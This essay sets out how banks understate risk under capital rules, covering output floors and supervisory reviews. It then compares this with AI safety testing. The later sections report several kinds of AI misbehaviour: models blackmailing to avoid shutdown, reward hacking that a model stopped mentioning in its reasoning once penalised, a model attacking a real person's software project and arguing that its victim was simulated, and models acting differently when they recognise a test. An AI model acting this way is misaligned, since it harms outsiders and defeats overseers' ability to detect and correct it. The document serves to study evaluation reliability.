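A bank can lower its risk forecast without entering a false number by choosing a permitted method that tends to produce lower forecasts. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examined such choices at 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. One choice is whether to replay past market movements or generate a wide range of random scenarios, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. In the paper's most cautious estimate, banks that used Monte Carlo reported about 10% more risk. Banks that used more than the required year of market data reported about 50%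 more risk. Banks with little equity were on average about 30% less likely to make the more conservative choices.

The 10% figure is more convincing than the 50% figure because it allows for permanent differences between banks, though it is only borderline significant. Only one bank changed the length of its data, so the 50% figure compares different banks, which may also have held different investments. Banks with longer data also had losses above their forecasts about 38% more often, which is unexpected if they were more careful. Mariathasan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the crisis years, when data from calmer times made forecasts too low.

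Forecasts from the less conservative methods failed more often, but usually not often enough to trigger a penalty, so banks could hold less capital with little risk of punishment. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), a later version of the study, adds that banks using a more lenient simulation method had more market risk but reported less. The European Central Bank's review of internal models also found that modelling choices helped banks underestimate their capital requirements.

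A bank needs its supervisor's approval for larger changes to its model. Mariathasan and colleagues found 252 approved changes, about 60% of which lowered capital requirements. Banks with little equity were less likely to adopt a stricter model, but no more likely to adopt a looser one. The economists think supervisors turned down some of the looser models these banks wanted, but they can't confirm this because their data don't include refused requests.

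### Making up for one risk with another

A bank needs capital for both its loans and its trading, so it can offset a higher risk figure for one by reporting a lower figure for the other. Abbassi and Schmidt (2018), in *A comprehensive view on risk reporting*, tested this with data on 38 German banks and 17,339 borrowers from 2008 to 2012. Like Behn and colleagues, they compared the default probabilities that different banks reported for the same borrower, but they looked at whether a bank's estimates were lower when its trading risk was higher.

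They did. A bank with one standard deviation more trading risk reported default probabilities 0.03 percentage points lower. Because the risk-weight formula is so steep for safe borrowers, that small difference reduced risk weights by about 3.6 percentage points. On a loan with a risk weight of 50%, that would cut the capital requirement by about 7%. The effect was stronger for banks that were short of capital and for borrowers about whom less was publicly known.

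It also appeared only under the version of the rules that let banks estimate the most figures themselves. That freedom may cause the problem, or banks planning to use the freedom may have chosen that version. Abbassi and Schmidt recommend that supervisors look at all of a bank's risks together. An AI developer that paid a single charge based on several tests would have a similar reason to raise whichever score was easiest to influence.

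### Honest error, selection or strategy

These economists couldn't observe bankers' intentions. Behn and colleagues say they aren't suggesting outright fraud, and Abbassi and Schmidt think the banks stayed within the discretion the rules allowed. The dispute is over whether banks used that discretion to hold less capital or understated risk unintentionally.

Honest error explains the wide disagreements that Firestone and Rezende found, because banks with different data and methods will disagree even when they all try to be accurate. It explains less well the bias found in German loans, syndicated loans and trading forecasts, which grew when banks were short of capital. A bank that is just bad at forecasting should sometimes overstate risk and sometimes understate it, and shouldn't become more optimistic whenever its capital runs low.

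Rigid rules could also lead to honest errors, if banks had to keep using an approved model they knew was out of date. But Behn and colleagues found that reported risk weights were lower and losses higher where the German rules gave banks more freedom. The pattern wasn't statistically reliable once they accounted for differences between banks and borrowers, so it is only weak evidence against this explanation.

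Selection can bias the recorded estimates even if every bank is honest. Suppose three banks compete to lend to a firm whose true chance of default is 1%, and each bank's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the bank with the lowest estimate wins, the estimate in the register will average about 0.75%, which is 25% too low. That is about the size of the gap that Behn and colleagues found between loans to the same firm. Once estimates set capital requirements, an optimistic bank needs less capital and can offer a cheaper loan, so it should win more often than before. This would also explain why the extra error appeared in new loans while the estimates for existing customers didn't change.

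Behn and colleagues accept that selection may have played a part. They argue that it isn't the whole explanation, mainly because an optimistic bank should charge lower interest rates, while the German banks charged higher ones. That argument depends on interest rate data that cover only about 4% of the loan records. Selection of this kind also can't explain the trading forecasts, because banks don't compete for customers by forecasting their own trading losses.

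Deliberate use of discretion fits the widest range of results, including the link with low capital, the stronger effects for private companies and the choice of looser trading models. It probably wasn't the only cause. The German loans in particular could easily reflect both selection and judgements that favoured the bank, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

The cause makes little difference to depositors, because the bank has too little capital either way, but it affects what a regulator can do. Fines for false reports wouldn't apply to a bank that won a customer because of an honest mistake, or to the developer that released the best of twenty versions. Behn and colleagues also doubt that the problem would disappear if supervisors wrote the models themselves. They would expect less bias, but banks could still lend more to borrowers whose risk the supervisor's model underestimated.

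## What output floors fix and what they leave open

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, a limit on how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. The agreement's abstract, reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D424*, describes "excessive variability" in risk-weighted assets as a key problem to reduce. Many people had lost faith in banks' reported figures during the financial crisis. The Edge Singapore reports that the Committee had also found that banks' models produced very different figures for the same assets.

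The Committee had already included a floor when it first let banks use their own models for loans. That floor settled at 80% of what the previous rules would have required. Countries interpreted it differently, and it became awkward to apply once banks stopped calculating the old figures. The 2017 floor is based on the current standardised approach instead. Its level of 72.5% was a compromise between governments that wanted a higher floor and those that wanted a lower one.

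### How the floor works

A bank with approved models calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with the models and once with the regulator's table. It then uses

risk-weighted assets = max(internal figure, 72.5% × standardised figure).

Suppose the standardised figure is 100. If the internal figure is 80, the bank uses 80 and needs 6.4 of capital at a requirement of 8%. If the internal figure is 60, the bank uses the floor of 72.5 and needs 5.8 of capital instead of 4.8. If the internal figure is 50, the bank still needs 5.8.

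The floor sets a minimum of 72.5, so a bank whose models give 120 uses 120 and needs 9.6 of capital. People sometimes describe the floor as a cap on the internal figure, as Mehta does, but a cap would let that bank report 72.5, which would reward the riskiest banks.

The 2017 agreement lets a supervisor cap the increase caused by the floor at 25% of the bank's own figure while the country phases the floor in. If the floor is 70% of a standard figure of 100, a bank with an internal figure of 50 would use 62.5 instead of 70. If it cut its estimate to 40, it would use 50. For banks with very low estimates, the temporary cap therefore restores the incentive to lower them further, which the floor was meant to remove.

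### What a bank can still gain by understating risk

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a false estimate, but the riskiest banks can still gain the most. The table shows how much a bank could save if its standardised figure is 100 and supervisors don't detect the false estimate.

| Internal figure if the bank is honest | Capital if honest | Lowest capital it can reach | Largest saving |
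|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 |

A bank whose true figure is 80 still gains by reporting 72.5. A bank whose true figure is 60 gains nothing by lying or by becoming safer. If it replaced its worst loans and brought its true figure down to 50, its requirement would stay at 5.8. It could also let its true figure rise to 72.5 without having to hold more capital. An AI developer already paying the minimum under a similar rule would save nothing by tuning its models to the tests or by doing real safety work.

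The same effect can change which loans a bank prefers. Suppose the regulator's table gives two companies without credit ratings the same weight of 100%, while the bank's model gives one 30% and the other 90%. With no floor, a loan of 1 million euros needs 24,000 euros of capital for the safe company and 72,000 for the risky one. Once the floor determines the bank's total capital requirement, either loan adds 58,000 euros to it. The bank then has less reason to favour the safe company, although it would still bear the losses if the risky one failed.

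The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a low estimate in one department can be offset by a high figure in another. Suppose the bank uses models for only half of its business, and each half has a standardised figure of 50. The half without models contributes 50 to the internal total, so the other half can fall to 22.5, which is 55% below its standardised figure, before the total reaches the floor of 72.5. A bank that modelled everything could go only 27.5% below.

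All of this depends on a second figure that the bank can't influence. A bank can still choose borrowers whose risk weights in the table are too low, but it can't lower those weights by changing its own estimate of the borrowers' risk.

### The leverage ratio and limits on modelling

The leverage ratio is an even simpler backstop because it ignores risk weights. Under the international minimum, a bank must hold Tier 1 capital, the part of its capital best able to absorb losses, equal to at least 3% of its total exposures. The risk-based minimum for Tier 1 capital is 6% of risk-weighted assets.

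A bank with 1,000 billion euros of exposures and an average risk weight of 40% needs 24 billion of capital under the risk-based rule and 30 billion under the leverage ratio. It must meet both, so the 30 billion applies, and lowering its risk estimates would not reduce the capital it needs. But it could move into riskier assets until its average weight reached 50% without needing more capital. Together, the two rules make it harder to profit from false estimates and limit how much risk a bank can add without more capital.

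The 2017 agreement also restricted what banks may model. They can no longer use their own models for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or computer failures. For loans to large companies, they can still estimate the probability of default but must use the regulator's figure for the share of the loan they would lose. This second restriction is sensible because the American banks in Firestone and Rezende's survey disagreed widely about losses on the same loans.

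Another change set a minimum default probability of 0.05% for company loans. This would have done little to correct the understated default risk that Behn and colleagues found among apparently safe German borrowers. If a bank reports a probability of 0.06% for a group of firms and 0.54% of them default, the actual rate is nine times the bank's estimate, even though the estimate is above the minimum.

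Regulators can also remove the reward for looking safe on a particular date. The largest American banks must hold extra capital because of their importance to the financial system. This surcharge depends partly on year-end figures, which a bank can improve for a few days. A proposal described in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) would use daily or monthly averages for some of these figures. It would also change the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. For a bank with 1 trillion dollars of risk-weighted assets, crossing a threshold would then raise required capital by 1 billion dollars instead of 5 billion, so the bank would have less reason to rearrange its business to stay just below the threshold.

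### Penalties for failed forecasts

Under the Basel rule from the 1990s, a bank calculated its capital requirement for trading by multiplying its value-at-risk, a forecast that daily trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100, by at least 3. The multiplier rose to 3.4 once losses had exceeded the forecast five times in 250 trading days, and in steps to 4 once they had exceeded it ten times.

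A bank that estimates its risk accurately should expect 2.5 failures a year. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its risk by 10% should expect about 4.5, and in roughly half of all years it will have fewer than five and face no penalty. On average, it saves about 4% of its capital instead of 10%. A bank that understates by 20% also saves about 4%, because it faces the penalty much more often. The multiplier therefore removes most, but not all, of the gain from a moderate understatement.

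This is consistent with Mariathasan and colleagues' finding that banks using lenient methods usually escaped a penalty. The penalty also stops growing after ten failures. A bank that reported half its true risk would have about 30 failures a year and face the top multiplier of 4. It would still need about a third less capital than an honest bank, unless its supervisor withdrew the model.

Newer Basel rules make withdrawal more automatic. A trading desk whose losses exceed this kind of forecast more than 12 times in a year must return to the standardised approach. On the same bell-curve assumption, a desk would have to understate its risk by about 28% before it could expect 12 such losses in a year, so the rule is aimed more at bad models than at those that slightly understate risk.

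### The European Central Bank's review

Supervisors can also inspect the models themselves. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a targeted review of internal models in 2016. According to the ECB's *TRIM project report*, the review included 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, covering loans, trading and the risk that a trading partner fails to pay.

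The review produced more than 5,000 findings, or about 25 per investigation, and binding orders to correct the problems. It raised risk-weighted assets by about 275 billion euros, or 12%, for the models investigated. At a capital requirement of 8%, that increase corresponds to 22 billion euros of capital. The ECB (2021) explained that the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated". The banks' average ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points, according to *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks*.

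The 12% figure is far below Behn and colleagues' 76% for German banks, but the two measure different things. The German estimate relied on defaults during a severe recession, while the ECB mainly checked whether models complied with the rules and gave reliable, comparable results. Some of the ECB's increase may come from a stricter reading of the rules rather than from evidence that banks had been too optimistic. The ECB also concentrated on the topics it thought contributed most to unjustified differences between banks, so the 12% may not apply to models it didn't examine.

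Even so, inspection can find errors that a floor would not correct. If a bank's internal figure is 80 and the correct figure is 12% higher, at 89.6, a floor of 72.5 has no effect because 80 is already above it. The bank then holds 6.4 of capital when it should hold almost 7.2.

The review took a lot of time and staff, and supervisors can't rely on it indefinitely. As in Germany, an approved model can become less accurate for new loans without changing, so supervisors have to keep comparing its forecasts with what happens to new borrowers.

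### The United States plans to drop credit models

The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the output floor and the revised rules for credit and operational risk were in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions by October 2025. The United States is the most important exception. Canada's regulator had paused its floor at 67.5% earlier in 2025.

In March 2026, American regulators published a proposal that, for loans, goes further than a floor. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the "elimination of internal models for credit risk" its most significant departure from the international standard. According to the summary in *Regulatory Capital* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, the existing internal approaches would disappear from the capital framework. Large banks would use a single new set of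 standardised calculations, leaving no internal figure for credit risk that a floor could limit.

The largest American banks already face a stricter rule than the Basel floor. They calculate their requirements under two frameworks and must meet the higher one. If the internal figure is 60 and the standardised figure is 100, the bank uses 100. According to the law firm Chapman, this amounts to a floor of 100% of the American standardised figure and rests on a 2010 law known as the Collins Amendment. The new plan would end this double calculation. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who dissented, wanted to keep it because different methods can reveal different risks, and he thought keeping it would add little complexity.

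Banks' own judgement would still affect some credit weights. A company that counts as investment grade, meaning unlikely to default, would get a weight of 65%. American law doesn't allow these rules to rely on rating agencies, so the bank would assess the company itself under the regulators' definition. If the weight would otherwise be 100%, a favourable assessment would reduce the capital required for a $1 million loan from $80,000 to $52,000.

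The proposal would also drop a requirement that such companies have securities listed on an exchange. The change is meant to help sound private businesses that the listing rule excludes, but it removes a condition that an outsider can check. Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates was stronger for private companies, the borrowers this change would add.

For trading, the plan keeps internal models and, in Barr's words, "rejects that output floor entirely". It would instead use the standardised figure as a cap. An example with a standardised figure of 100 shows the difference, if each rule applies to trading alone.

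| Internal figure | With a 72.5% floor | With the proposed American cap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72.5 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 120 | 120 | 100 |

A bank could then lower its requirement even below 72.5 percent by understating risk, and a bank whose own model showed unusually high risk wouldn't have to hold extra capital for it. One argument for the cap is that a bank that builds a careful model would never need more capital than one that relies on the table. Traders' forecasts also face daily checks, and the Federal Reserve runs its own stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a crisis. But Barr pointed out that regulators are relaxing the stress tests too.

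Federal Reserve staff said that the package's overall requirements would be higher than under the Basel rules, which Bowman attributed mainly to the standardised treatment of credit. Barr counted more than 20 material departures that make the package weaker than Basel. Compared with the current American rules, the proposals would lower the largest banks' core capital requirements by 2.4%, or by 4.8% when combined with the changes to stress tests.

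Barr also objected to how regulators had justified relaxing a stricter version of the leverage ratio that applies to the largest banks in November 2025. He dissented from that decision (Federal Reserve, 2025). Supporters had said the effect would be small because the risk-based rules were strong, but four months later regulators proposed weakening those rules. According to Barr, the earlier change made the resulting cut in Tier 1 requirements 0.6 percentage points larger for the biggest bank groups and 2.3 points larger for their deposit-taking banks.

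None of the March plan is final. Bowman told Congress on December 1, 2026 that the Federal Reserve should vote on the final rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

### Europe is phasing in a floor that it may weaken

The EU's floor started at 50% in 2025 and rises by five points a year to 70% in 2029, then to 72.5% in 2030. At the 2026 level of 55%, a bank with an internal figure of 60 and a standardised figure of 100 doesn't yet need more capital. According to freewritings.law's *Outline CRR III CRD VI final Basel III standards* (2024), one aim of the EU law was to strengthen the framework without significantly raising overall capital requirements. The law therefore includes several temporary concessions, some lasting until the end of 2032.

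One of these concessions makes the floor depend on the bank's own estimate again. The table gives companies without a credit rating a weight of 100%, but for the floor calculation a bank may use 65% if it estimates the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less. This lowers the weight after applying the full floor from 72.5% to about 47%, and the capital for a loan of 1 million euros from 58,000 to about 37,700 euros. If a company's true probability of default is 0.6%, a bank that understates it by a quarter, about the gap that Behn and colleagues found, would report 0.45% and qualify for the lower weight.

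Walker (2025) reports in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* that the full floor would add 500 billion euros to EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, an average increase of 8%. Making the temporary concessions permanent would reduce requirements more than any other reform under discussion in November 2026, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026). Changes to the treatment of trading would help some banks and hurt others.

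France's bank supervisor has pushed for permanent changes to the output floor, against resistance from supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). The French supervisor argues that the ECB's review and later repairs to credit models have already dealt with unjustified differences in risk weights. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports that one of its deputy heads repeated this argument in December.

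If the models are now accurate, the floor mostly penalises banks whose loans are safer than the table assumes. But the review corrected the models once, and banks still have an incentive to report low figures. A floor limits the damage if estimates drift again before anyone notices. The French case would be stronger with evidence that estimates for loans made since the review have matched defaults, including at banks short of capital.

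The American decision has made the EU's choice harder (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe’s next chore*). Barr had predicted that rejecting the floor would encourage others to do the same. The French campaign fits that prediction, though French officials had opposed a high floor long before. The European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, aimed to give its advice on revisions by the end of 2026 (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*).

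Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has set its version to start on January 1, 2027, with a floor of 60% that rises to 72.5% in 2030. *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* (Mok, 2026) reports that Barclays expects an increase in risk-weighted assets that could erode the relief it gets from a separate, bank-specific requirement, while Lloyds expects to benefit twice. *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the British regulator is also under pressure over trading, because specialists think the American rules give banks more reason to adopt internal models.

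### What banks object to

Banks' main complaint is that standardised tables are too crude, so they require too much capital for safe business. Bowman partly agrees, arguing that excessive requirements for low-risk activities have pushed lending towards companies outside bank regulation. If so, a strict table could make banks look safer while some of the risk moves to lenders that regulators watch less closely.

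A survey by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), an industry trade body, estimates how much the American proposal would raise capital requirements for trading. According to ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026), they would rise by about 89% if banks used the standardised approach for everything, and by about 30% with the mix of models and tables that supervisors currently approve.

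These figures give a rough estimate of how much a floor would raise requirements. If trading requirements start at 100, they would rise to 189 using the table and 130 with the current mix of models. A floor at 72.5% of the table's figure, applied to trading alone, would be 137. That would raise the industry's total by about 5% over the current mix, though some banks would face a much larger increase and others none.

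The survey leaves out the offsetting effect of changes to stress tests. Federal Reserve staff agree that risk-weighted assets for trading would rise, but they calculate that core capital requirements for market risk would fall by about 6% once those changes are included. They expect a moderate increase for a broader group of trading activities.

The gap between 189 and 130 could mean that the table overstates risk, as banks believe, or that the models understate it, as a sceptic would argue. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare both figures with later losses, including losses in a crisis.

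### Whether floors have changed banks' behaviour

There is very little evidence yet that the 2017 floor has changed how banks estimate risk or choose borrowers. The Basel Committee's regular monitoring can't show whether it has, because its estimates make no assumptions about how banks respond, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee. The BIS's *Basel III risk-based capital ratios increase* (2025) estimates that applying all the final reforms to large international banks' positions at the end of 2024 would raise their minimum Tier 1 capital by 1.4% on average. That average includes reforms other than the floor and is little guide to the effect on banks with unusually low risk estimates.

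The older 80% floor evidently didn't make banks' risk estimates accurate. EU law included a version of it during most of the years that Behn and colleagues studied, and German banks still understated the risk of their loans. The floor may have prevented larger errors, but we can't tell from the German data how much lower the estimates would have been without it.

The EU's gradual phase-in could provide a better test. As the floor rises, it will start to determine some banks' capital requirements before others'. A bank that has reached the floor no longer saves capital by lowering its estimates. If capital savings drive understatement, that bank's estimates for new loans should become more accurate than those of banks still above the floor. Researchers could compare the two groups' estimates for the same borrowers, as Behn and colleagues did. They would also need to check whether banks at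 the floor had moved towards riskier borrowers with the same standardised weight, which could offset the benefit of better estimates.

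## What happens when AI models are trained or tuned towards a test

Economists can compare a bank's forecast with the defaults that follow, but AI researchers have no record of catastrophes to compare with a safety score. Instead, they usually train a model to do well on one test and then check whether it also improves on tests that the training didn't target.

### Training against a test of blackmail

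In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22%.

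The researchers first trained the model against the test, which they call an obvious first step. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI had resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and follow established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts more often explained its ethical reasons for resisting. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

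The model then appeared to have almost no misalignment left. But this training didn't reduce misalignment on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

A model trained on a different set of data did equally well on the honeypots and better on the separate audit. This data consists of conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice, so the AI never faces the dilemma itself.

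| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots | Separate audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% | Starting point |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% | No reduction in misalignment |
| Advice to people in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% | Best overall result |

If a regulator charged 1 million dollars for each percentage point of misbehaviour on the honeypots, either kind of training would save the developer 21 million dollars, whether the fix was narrow or broad. A developer that cared only about the charge would have had no reason to continue after the first method reached 1%, whereas Anthropic's audit gave it a reason to.

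The broad fix also needed 28 times less data. Real safety work can therefore take fewer resources than test-tuning, at least once someone has done the hard part of discovering how. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%, so a developer that copied the general idea but skipped this step would have gained almost nothing.

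Other broad methods worked too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model can't have learned the right answer to the test from them. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

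Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. The company trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. They found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on what they had read. An inspector who knew only how a model was trained in the final stage wouldn't know what the model had learned from it.

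In all of this work, "safer" means a model did better on another test, which Anthropic also built. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a rate of zero on their evaluations doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many safety evaluations rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the model may keep misbehaving but stop mentioning it there.

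Google saw this happen by accident when a penalty for reward hacking, such as passing a coding task's checks without solving the task, also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. The company estimated the effect from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

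Suppose the model began with 100 hacks and that hacks rose in line with those features, to 126. It would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end. An inspector who counted the hacks the model mentioned would have reported a 10% improvement, while hacking rose by 26%. An inspector who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement.

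In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, though the evidence is one small run and one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this episode as a reason Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had earlier seen the same pattern when it penalised deceptive reasoning, as its model learned to hide the signs of the behaviour but continued it.

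If a regulator's score depended partly on how often a model admits to bad behaviour, a developer could train on similar scores in good faith and unintentionally end up with a model that admits to it less often.

### Newer Claude models attack less and suspect more

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked someone outside the test. It submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

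*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such behaviour is, using 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge gave the model a target it was allowed to attack and a summary of its failed attempts so far. The researchers tested eight models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

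| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
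| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A charge based on this test would treat Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 alike. But GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because an attack looked too difficult, and OpenAI's more capable later models attacked more often. GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect weak hacking skills, just as a model with no knowledge of chemistry can pass a test of refusals.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look much safer, with attack rates of 1% or less, but they also suspected much more often that the challenge was a test of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from evaluation awareness.

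Suppose a later model never attacks when it recognises the test, but attacks as often as Mythos 5, 60% of the time, when it doesn't. It would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%, and in about 99.5% to match Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%. So unless the model recognised the test in almost every run, some of the improvement must be real. Counting the runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test can't show how often it recognised one, because it may do so without writing it down.

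The same team also replayed the July incident in simulation. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added notes to the model's summary of its work, and let it continue. The notes indicated that the owner of the software project was a real person with no part in the test. When asked whether an attack would hurt a real person, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that it would as the researchers added more notes, but its behaviour didn't change. With 16 notes, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

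Five other models often attacked even when they said, if asked, that an attack would hurt real people, although this result depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. A developer could get excellent scores with such models on a test that only asks what they think is right.

Those five included Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which had almost perfect scores on the 100 new challenges. The replay was harder because the model began with an attack already under way. Still, both tests concern the same misbehaviour, and a regulator who used only the new challenges would have missed the problem. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked in the replay. The researchers think greater awareness of being tested may partly explain this too.

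### Believing that nothing is real

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra said its tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra's 32% attack rate could therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

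Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count such attacks as evidence of a failure. GPT-6 Astra's attacks were outside its instructions even in a simulation, and models can be wrong about what is real. During the July incident, Mythos 5 called the person it was attacking a simulated persona. When the researchers later asked models whether this person was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model. For example, it argued that the project's owner must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would let the model continue its task.

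A developer whose regulatory charge depended on this test could excuse a bad score by arguing that the model had detected that nobody was in danger. The regulator would have trouble disproving this.

### How much a recognised test is worth

Other researchers share AISI's suspicion that awareness inflates scores. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with published weights on more than 1,000 scenarios that gave them opportunities to deceive, cheat or undermine oversight. The best model showed risky behaviour in 14% of cases and the worst in 73%. Newer generations did far better than older ones, and the researchers suggest that models may increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. Better safety training would produce the same pattern, so the improvement alone is weak evidence of awareness. The researchers kept words such as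 "test" and "benchmark" out of their prompts, but a model might still guess that it was being tested if the situation was implausible.

Kovařík and colleagues give an example of how a test loses its value when a model can recognise it. An evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a coding model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would sabotage a random 1% of its tasks. The model then completes 1,000 tests without sabotaging any. A misaligned model that couldn't recognise the tests would have a 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, chance of doing this, so the evaluator could be almost certain that the model is safe. But a misaligned model that recognised every test would always pass, so the evaluator would learn nothing from the result.

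The cases in between follow from the same arithmetic. If a misaligned model recognises a share *r* of the tests and behaves well on those, it passes all 1,000 with a probability of

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^1000.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
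| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If a model recognises 99% of tests, 1,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 10 tests it can't recognise. A regulator who doubted a score would gain very little by ordering more tests of the same kind. This calculation assumes that the model never mistakes real work for a test. A model that often made that mistake would also behave well in much of its real work.

Kovařík and colleagues also cite an experiment in which selection alone produced this behaviour in digital organisms, simple programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers tried to prevent fast copying by checking the organisms' speed during test periods, but the organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly except during those periods. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model is also using selection.

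Models may also deliberately underperform on capability tests. Google considers this possibility in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, when assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

### Choosing which score to publish

Developers can also improve their results by choosing what to submit. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test unreleased models in private and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

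Some of the top version's lead was probably luck, as with the developer that released the best of twenty versions. Meta's versions presumably weren't all equally good, so testing many would also have helped it find a better one. Nobody who saw only the published score could have told how much of the lead was luck.

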